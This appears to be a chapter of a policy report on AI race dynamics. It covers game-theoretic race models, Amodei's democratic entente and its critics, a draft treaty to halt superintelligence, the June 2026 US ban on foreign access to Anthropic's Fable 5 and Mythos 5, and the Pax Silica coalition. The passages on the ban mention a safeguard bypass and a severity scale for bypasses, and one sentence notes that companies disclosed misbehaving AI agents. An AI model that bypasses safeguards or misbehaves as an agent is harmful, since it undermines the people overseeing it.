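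A real slowdown in development would reduce the lead more, but perhaps by less than one would expect. By the Institute's figures, 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. If that relation held, American laboratories could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

But individual companies decide whether to use a country's lead for safety. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that paused for four months might therefore fall behind its American rivals even if America stayed ahead of China. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial"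 in such a race. It also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This is some evidence that a leading company will give up part of its lead for safety. But six weeks is a small part of a seven-month lead, and the club would need common rules to make its other members do the same.

The lead is also probably too short. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he thinks America's lead is usually a year at most, so even one extra year would use it up. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that safety needs many years. If either is right, the United States probably cannot get the time it needs from its lead alone. It would also have to slow China, either by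 agreement or by making it harder for China to follow American models.

### A race decided in one move

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and everyone's payoff is 0.

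A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's safety level in equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its choice alone, is

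*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if that ratio is above 1. For example, take a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by going just below 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to it, against 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for letting the leader win, so it would cut its safety and overtake. The leader foresees this and goes down to 0.6. The second team would now have to go below 0.3 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets by losing, so it stays behind. The leader wins with a 40% chance of disaster. With enmity of 1 and the same lead, the chance is 70%.

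More teams tend to raise the risk, because the best two are then likely to be closer in skill. A large *μ* lowers the risk, because cutting corners seldom changes who wins when skill varies widely. If the teams are equally skilled, the most reckless one wins.

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Surprisingly, the more the teams know, the greater the danger on average. One reason is that a team that discovers a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

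### Fewer racers and more enmity

A club could reduce the number of racers by merging its members' projects, as Belfield's partnership eventually would. But dividing the world into two opposing blocs could make each more afraid of the other winning. Armstrong's model gives a rough estimate of the net effect. The figures below are averages over all the leads that chance might produce, with *μ* set to 1 and every team's capability public.

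| Racers | Enmity | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |

Merging five racers into two cuts the risk by more than a third if enmity stays the same. If enmity doubles, the whole benefit disappears. The risk figures are far too crude to be forecasts of real AI disasters, but they show that the effects of fewer racers and greater enmity can be about equally large. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a merged project might be more skilled than its parts and so have a longer lead.

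In this model, chip controls without a merger are the worst combination unless they lengthen the lead. American companies would keep competing with one another, so there would be just as many racers, and the rival would become more hostile. US policy so far has been closer to this combination than to Belfield's partnership.

### Races in which rivals can respond

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and the race ends. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model a race that unfolds over time. A government can wait before using a risky technology and learn more about it, but it has to weigh the value of waiting against the chance that a rival will act sooner.

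Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed whenever they like. Each firm's capability *A* grows at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any moment at a rate *λ*, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Until then a firm earns

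exp(*αA* − *βB*),

where *B* is the rival's capability and *α* is larger than *β*. Its own progress raises its profit, and the rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China as well.

They compare *racing*, in which both firms always go at full speed, with *pacing*, in which the firms end up advancing together no faster than safety does. If the rate *λ* is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

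- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the risk is too low to restrain anyone, and lasting mutual pacing is impossible.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.5, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is about 39%. The firms will not pace below that rate, because they lose only their own profits in a disaster and ignore the harm to everyone else. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would be more cautious.

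In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each side expects. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm has a small lead and is level with safety. If it expects to pace with its rival later, it slows down and lets the rival catch up. If it expects the rival to race regardless, it races at once, because that gives it a payoff of 0.3448, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down and then racing.

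In this example, a leader that slows down gives up its whole lead. Amodei's coalition is meant to slow down and still stay ahead, but Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy never produces that outcome. A leader whose AI development is far ahead of safety doesn't slow down, because by then it would lose too much by waiting.

Faster safety research favours pacing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk is enough to deter the firms from racing. If the risk instead grows in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. Patience also favours pacing, because more patient firms give more weight to disasters in the distant future.

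The model has a single safety level that protects both firms, as if all safety research were public. A club that kept its safety methods secret would break that assumption, and its rival's safety would advance more slowly. Even a hostile club therefore has a reason to publish its safety methods, although some of them also make AI systems more capable.

Secrecy about capability causes a different problem, because a firm can race without its rival knowing. If safety advances at half of full speed and the rival keeps to that pace, a firm that races undetected for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if such cheating is detected quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators as a remedy, which is also the first step of Amodei's plan.

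So information raises the danger in Armstrong's model but can reduce it in Fudenberg and Koh's. The models also differ on rivalry. Raising *β* from 1 to 1.5, so that each firm suffers more from the other's progress, lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25. The firms then gain less from racing together and have more reason to stop, but racing remains stable up to the same level of risk as before.

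The models differ mostly over whether a rival has time to respond. If AI improves over years and each side can see roughly what the other is doing, Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, and a club that raises tension could still reach an understanding with its rival. If recursive self-improvement lets one side win within weeks, the race looks more like the one in Armstrong's model, where enmity is simply dangerous.

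### When a country would rather stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries deciding whether to race toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. In the model, a country can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, which adds no risk. A catastrophe would hurt both countries, whichever caused it. Each country's choice depends on four variables: how far one country is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build ASI.

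The cost of losing control can be greater than the value of winning. A government that put it at three times the value of a safe victory would count a 15% risk as a loss of 0.45, or nearly half the prize. Depending on the variables, the countries end up in one of four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause, because the catastrophe frightens them more than losing does.
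- **Preemption.** Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Trust.** Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- **Subversion.** The front-runner pauses, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

A joint pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Moderate uncertainty also makes it easier, because neither country can be sure there is a race to win. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" describes the case least favourable to a pause, in which the winner takes everything.

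The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies this model to Amodei's September essay. It places his plan in Subversion, since he wants America to slow down while chip controls stop China from overtaking. It also argues that the laggard stops racing when it comes to fear the catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips does not increase that fear. This seems too strong, because the distance between the countries is one of the model's variables, and a laggard with almost no chance of winning has little to gain by racing. But the article has a point about Amodei's priorities. By its count, his essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, though sharing that data might do more to convince Chinese leaders that the danger is real.

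In this model, a joint pause removes all the risk because there are only two countries and neither can race in secret. In reality, one of them might cheat or a third country might catch up, so the model probably makes a pause look safer than it would be.

### Would the winner control what it built?

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked Amodei's plan in the month it appeared, calling it the "entente delusion". He argued that the plan assumes whoever builds superhuman AI first will control it. If nobody knows how to do that, the democracies would lose control of the AI they had raced to build, and the whole world would suffer. Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to set safety standards at home for their own protection, and to build AI tools that people can control.

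Amodei replies that careful developers can make AI safe if they have enough time, and that they would stop if they came to believe otherwise. The dispute is therefore partly about how much time safety needs, and estimates of the lead support the critics on this point. A seven-month lead is shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, and a twelve-month lead would only match the low end of that range.

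*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes the related argument that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If ASI would give its owner decisive military power, a rival about to lose the race has a strong motive to sabotage the leader's project or even go to war. AI that powerful would also be catastrophic if people lost control of it. And a government that owned it might no longer need to listen to its citizens, which would defeat the purpose of a democratic coalition.

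Katzke and Futerman regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The entente's supporters can still argue for racing within a trust dilemma, since a country that isn't confident its rival will hold back has reason to race.

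In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the value of winning the race. They doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely, and they expect racing to undermine safety research and nuclear stability. They think cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could deliver most of the same benefits at much less risk. If they are right about the value of winning, the countries are not in the winner-takes-all case, and a joint pause is easier to reach.

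### How outsiders see the coalition

A country may take defensive steps that its rival sees as preparation for attack. The rival then arms itself, and both end up less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for never discussing it and argues that hostility toward China could create the danger he wants to avoid.

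The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay gives this objection some support. The essay called for both shared safety and tighter chip controls. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual and said its real aim was to contain Chinese AI. Global Times treated the safety part as a pretext for the rest, though a newspaper's attack is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

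Countries in neither bloc have a separate complaint. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, its governance cannot be limited to one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process for verifying frontier AI. It also proposes giving the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting tests, since they would share in any disaster but have no vote in the entente. However, the United Nations, unlike the coalition, has no control over chips or laboratories.

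### What if the rival does not reciprocate?

The best reply to all these critics is that if one side holds back, it may give the other the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this argument against a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the institute pointed out that shortly after the call appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

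Verification is the other difficulty. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests covered the atmosphere, space and the sea but left out underground tests, because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Later limits on missiles worked because satellites could count the missiles. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. If the United States slowed down and China secretly did not, the Americans might find out too late.

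These replies are strong objections to a unilateral halt but weaker objections to seeking an agreement. Lifland, for example, would pause American research at once to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate hard. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down, which is close to the entente. The plan's main drawback is that the United States would lose part of its lead during the talks, though ChinaTalk's figures suggest that this loss might be smaller than many people fear.

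### A club that includes the rival

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the advance toward ASI, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later. Keeping the council small would make the rules easier to change.

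The main limits are on compute, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

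To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and watch how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At first inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips, but later they might rely on tamper-resistant devices built into the chips. The United States and China could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, since neither would completely trust a common inspectorate.

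Counting chips cannot detect a better algorithm, which might let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute. The agreement therefore also bans some kinds of AI research, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to look for violations. The research ban is the weakest part of the agreement, because a few researchers with a new idea are much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. They also admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and lacks political support today.

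The proposal would gain more time than the entente would. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

To make it last longer, the two countries would have to stop everyone else. They would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use chip export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of AI projects against countries that refused to join. The agreement would remove the most dangerous rivalry by putting both rivals in the club. But countries such as India and France would still have to accept limits that Washington and Beijing had written, just as Nuclear Suppliers Group customers did when the main suppliers agreed among themselves.

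## The June 2026 American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Amodei's entente would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreigners, allies included, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two newest models from Amodei's company, Anthropic. It lifted the ban after 18 days. In that time, allied governments asked for an exemption, discussed a joint scheme for access and talked about depending less on American models.

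### Who could use Mythos before the ban

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair a system and attackers break into it. In April Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own code, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 2 the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

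Glasswing was a small club run by a company, Anthropic. It admitted organisations that met Anthropic's security requirements and whose software many people depended on. These criteria made it more like Nordhaus's climate club than a military alliance.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

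### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

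On June 26 Lutnick partly relented, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", all American organisations. An unnamed source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) put their number at more than 100. The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the partners, so the first foreigners to regain access worked for American employers. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

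| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Nobody | More than 100 American organisations |
| July 1 | The general public | Selected American organisations, with foreign Glasswing partners still waiting |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Baran (2026) reports that the department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

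### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had become alarmed after learning that researchers at another company had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

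Accounts conflict about what happened in the days before the letter. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts could be right if different parts of the government gave different answers.

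Anthropic disputed the decision in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that other companies' models could already do what had alarmed the officials, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set by law. Anthropic had a commercial reason to object, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

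The government has published no evidence for its view. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter rested on the government's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's testers rated the original safeguards more highly than Lutnick did, although even strong safeguards may be too weak for a model this good at hacking.

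Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes the speculation and says that the department could end it by explaining itself. The treatment of OpenAI suggests that a grudge was not the whole explanation. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted customers at the government's request, although Anthropic had been given an order rather than a request.

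Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two rules the government might have been following. The first would restrict a model only if it let an adversary do something that other available tools did not. The second would restrict any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what other tools could do. Anthropic's defence succeeds under the first rule but is irrelevant under the second. Hoefer finds the second rule harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability that has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

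Neither rule fits what happened very well. The second would have covered GPT-5.5 and most other frontier models, which stayed on sale. It also doesn't explain why the ban ended, because the underlying model was as good at hacking on June 30 as on June 12. Only Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic's promises had changed. A developer that wants to avoid a similar order has no published threshold to stay below.

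### When a query counts as an export

American export law regulates transfers, and it is unclear what Anthropic exports when someone abroad uses Fable 5. If an engineer in Lyon asks the model to check some code, it processes the request in a data centre in Virginia and sends back an answer, but its weights stay in Virginia. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

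Lutnick's letter also required a licence for foreigners inside the United States, whether they would learn how the models were built or only use them. American law treats a company's sharing of controlled knowledge with a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export", since that person could take the knowledge home. This makes sense for a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who reads the code used to train a model and learns how to build one. It makes much less sense for a Canadian customer who asks the model to repair a website and learns nothing about how it was built.

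The department had long taken the opposite view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the department's website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

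Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, and neither fit well. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. It requires public notice and consultation between agencies. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had met these requirements. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

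The other provision lets the department write privately to a company and require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Private letters of this general kind are routine, and chipmakers have received them about particular Chinese customers. But this letter covered every foreigner, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for that.

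The government has a good policy argument for restricting queries, because guarding a model's weights achieves little if a foreign intelligence service can pay to use the model. But this is a reason for Congress to change the law, and it does not show that the law already covered queries.

No court has settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. The threat of another order remains useful to the government. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate with a voluntary review, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Companies in the encryption disputes of the 1990s, by contrast, could read the rule they had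 to obey.

Whether a query legally counts as an export affects how a technology club can work in practice. If it does, the United States can license the use of its models country by country, as it does with chips, and can withdraw a licence overnight. Otherwise, the government needs a new law or the companies' cooperation.

### Britain asks for an exemption

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore its access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of that, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relies on the same newspaper and also cites a single source, so the evidence for an outright refusal is thin. City AM adds that American officials expected to relax the ban for everyone or not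 at all, and they eventually lifted it for everyone. Britain waited 18 days for the ban to be lifted, compared with 12 years for Congress to relax the McMahon Act.

Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped to make Fable 5 safer. It was among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before the launch to find weaknesses. The order made no allowance for this help, although a club that wanted its partners to help with safety testing would have had good reason to treat testers differently from ordinary customers.

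It is easy to exaggerate how much the ban hurt allied users. The Next Web describes British hospitals and financial firms losing tools they had built into their work, but Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept running. If those included Mythos Preview, the Glasswing partners abroad lost an upgrade rather than their only tool. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) nevertheless reports that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The ban's speed worried governments more. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" of depending on a single provider.

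### The trusted partners scheme

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17, while both models were still switched off. They discussed a plan to give selected "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the most advanced American models, according to three diplomats quoted by Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The partners, which might be countries or companies, would use the models for cyber defence.

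Europeans pushed hardest for access to the models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France led the talks with the other leaders and technology executives and planned to press for European access. He had also discussed the options with Amodei. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the executives that it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models, because the two financial systems were connected.

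The leaders' written commitments were more general. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes their agreement on data sharing, impartial evaluations and "common standards" for assessing AI models. The leaders also asked a group of G7 cyber experts to share more information. These commitments did not entitle anyone to access a model. Bitter also points out that the G7 excludes China, so its rules could not be considered universal.

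After the summit Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks. The United States lifted the ban within that time, which removed the urgency, and no G7 government appears to have announced a working scheme by early December. The term "trusted partners" survived in American policy, where an executive order of June 2 had already allowed the government to help developers choose such partners for early access to new models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the American government gets access to a model before any of those partners. Allied governments had hoped at Evian to negotiate over who counted as trusted, but in practice Washington and the companies have decided.

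In September, Britain's AI Security Institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. News reports said that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until it had reviewed them. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list all the models. He told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

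### Sovereignty and cooperation among the allies

Allied governments talked a great deal about technological sovereignty, the ability to manage without foreign suppliers. The European Commission has proposed laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and chip industries, along with very large computing centres that it calls gigafactories. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* described these plans as already public on June 17, five days after Lutnick's letter, so they cannot have been a response to it. Britain's £500 million fund for home-grown AI developers also existed before the ban. The ban strengthened the argument for such programmes, and Bitter judges that it brought forward a debate about dependence that was already under way.

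Canada put more of its effort into joint rules. In September, its AI minister brought together ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety, and Carney signed a call for the control of frontier models launched at the United Nations. In October, Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) describes their plans to develop compatible security standards, share testing methods and perhaps run coordinated evaluations. If they succeed, a Canadian official could interpret a British test result, whereas the two blocs in the invented example could not interpret each other's results.

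The ban probably did little to bring this about. By the autumn, several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had misbehaved, and governments had new reasons to worry about safety. Canada and Britain were not forming a counter-bloc either, since they intend to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes the United States.

### Did the restrictions make anyone safer?

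The restrictions led to some safety work. With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, which affects ordinary programmers. It is unclear whether a ban was needed to bring about this work. The official quoted by Axios would say that a polite request had already failed, while Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor.

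Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

The scoring system could provide the threshold that was missing in June if, for example, a government said it would act only above a certain score. But the first criterion reflects Anthropic's position in the dispute, because a bypass that offers nothing new would score low even on a very sensitive subject. Anthropic has invited other developers to join, but the named partners are all American.

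Anthropic's promises on disclosure are also mostly to the American government, which will get early access to the company's strongest models, quick notice of serious bypasses and the chance to test the repairs. Anthropic hopes the arrangement could be the start of a template for global coordination, but *Redeploying Fable 5* contains no equivalent promises to allied governments. The British government may therefore learn of a new danger later than the American government, even though hospitals in both countries are exposed to the same attacks.

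The order was poorly suited to preventing misuse. A way around a safeguard works equally well for American and foreign criminals, yet the order would have left the Americans with full access if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. It makes more sense as a measure against foreign intelligence services, but it also shut out the British and Canadian defenders whom those services attack, and a Chinese agency could still use Chinese models. Anthropic found that one of these models, Kimi K2.7, could reproduce everything in the report that had prompted the ban.

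Defenders probably lost little over the 18 days. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so many organisations had a backlog to work through. The loss of trust may last longer. Andrew Bloster of the software company Black Duck said in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that security chiefs around the world had become wary of relying on models that could vanish from the market. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the same dilemma as with chips, in which a total ban pushes allies toward alternatives, while full openness lets capabilities reach people Washington does not trust. The allies do not yet have a frontier model of comparable strength. A company that wanted an immediate replacement could have used Kimi K2.7, but neither the American government nor its allies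 have any say over that model.

Vetting users could ease the dilemma. Mike Britton, an executive at the security company Abnormal AI, defended the limited release of Mythos 5 to approved American organisations as the right way to get the benefits of such a model without creating new risks. The same reasoning applies abroad. Glasswing had already chosen organisations in more than 15 countries based on what they protected and how well they guarded their access. On June 26 the government adopted the same method but excluded foreign organisations, so a water company in an allied country could meet every security requirement and still have to wait.

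## Pax Silica and the licensing of AI chips

On June 25, while the United States was barring foreigners from Fable 5, officials from more than 30 governments met in Washington for the second summit of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. In their founding declaration, members had pledged to try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. Britain had signed the declaration but still had to wait for the ban to end. Membership does not guarantee access to advanced chips either. Singapore was a founding member, but since November suppliers have needed an American licence to ship such chips there unless the buyer is an American company.

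### Who belongs

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on December 12, 2025. Counts of the founding signatories range from six to eleven. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* leaves out Israel, while NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) puts the number at eleven.

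Pax Silica almost certainly had seven signatories at its launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, and *Pax Silica* (2026), Hudson Institute's page for an event with Helberg, both list these seven. *Pax Silica*, a report by the Korean broadcaster KBS World, states that the UAE and the Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign, which explains the confusion over those two. The figure of eleven probably includes countries that joined in the following weeks.

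A government joins by signing the declaration, which sets no standard that a country could meet to qualify, as it could in Nordhaus's climate club. Joining is a political decision and can happen quickly. India had no part in the launch, and Bhandari (2026) recalls worries that it had missed its chance, but it signed in February, on the last day of an AI summit it hosted. Finland joined in April. The European Commission signed for the European Union on June 25, and the Netherlands, Germany and Greece signed the same week, according to *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2026).

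ITIF counted 25 signatories as of August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two totals agree if ITIF included the European Union and left out Taiwan, which had attended the launch as an observer. Canada also attended as an observer and has not joined.

Different groups of governments signed two later texts. In June, 35 governments signed a statement on AI opportunity, including Bahrain, which the coalition had not admitted (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). Only ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November: the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India. No European Union member signed it. The term "Pax Silica countries" could therefore refer to 10, 25 or 35 governments.

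### What the three texts promise

| | Pax Silica Declaration | Statement on AI opportunity | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 35, including non-members | 10, all members |
| Main subject | Secure supply chains | Growth and investment | Protecting technology and infrastructure |
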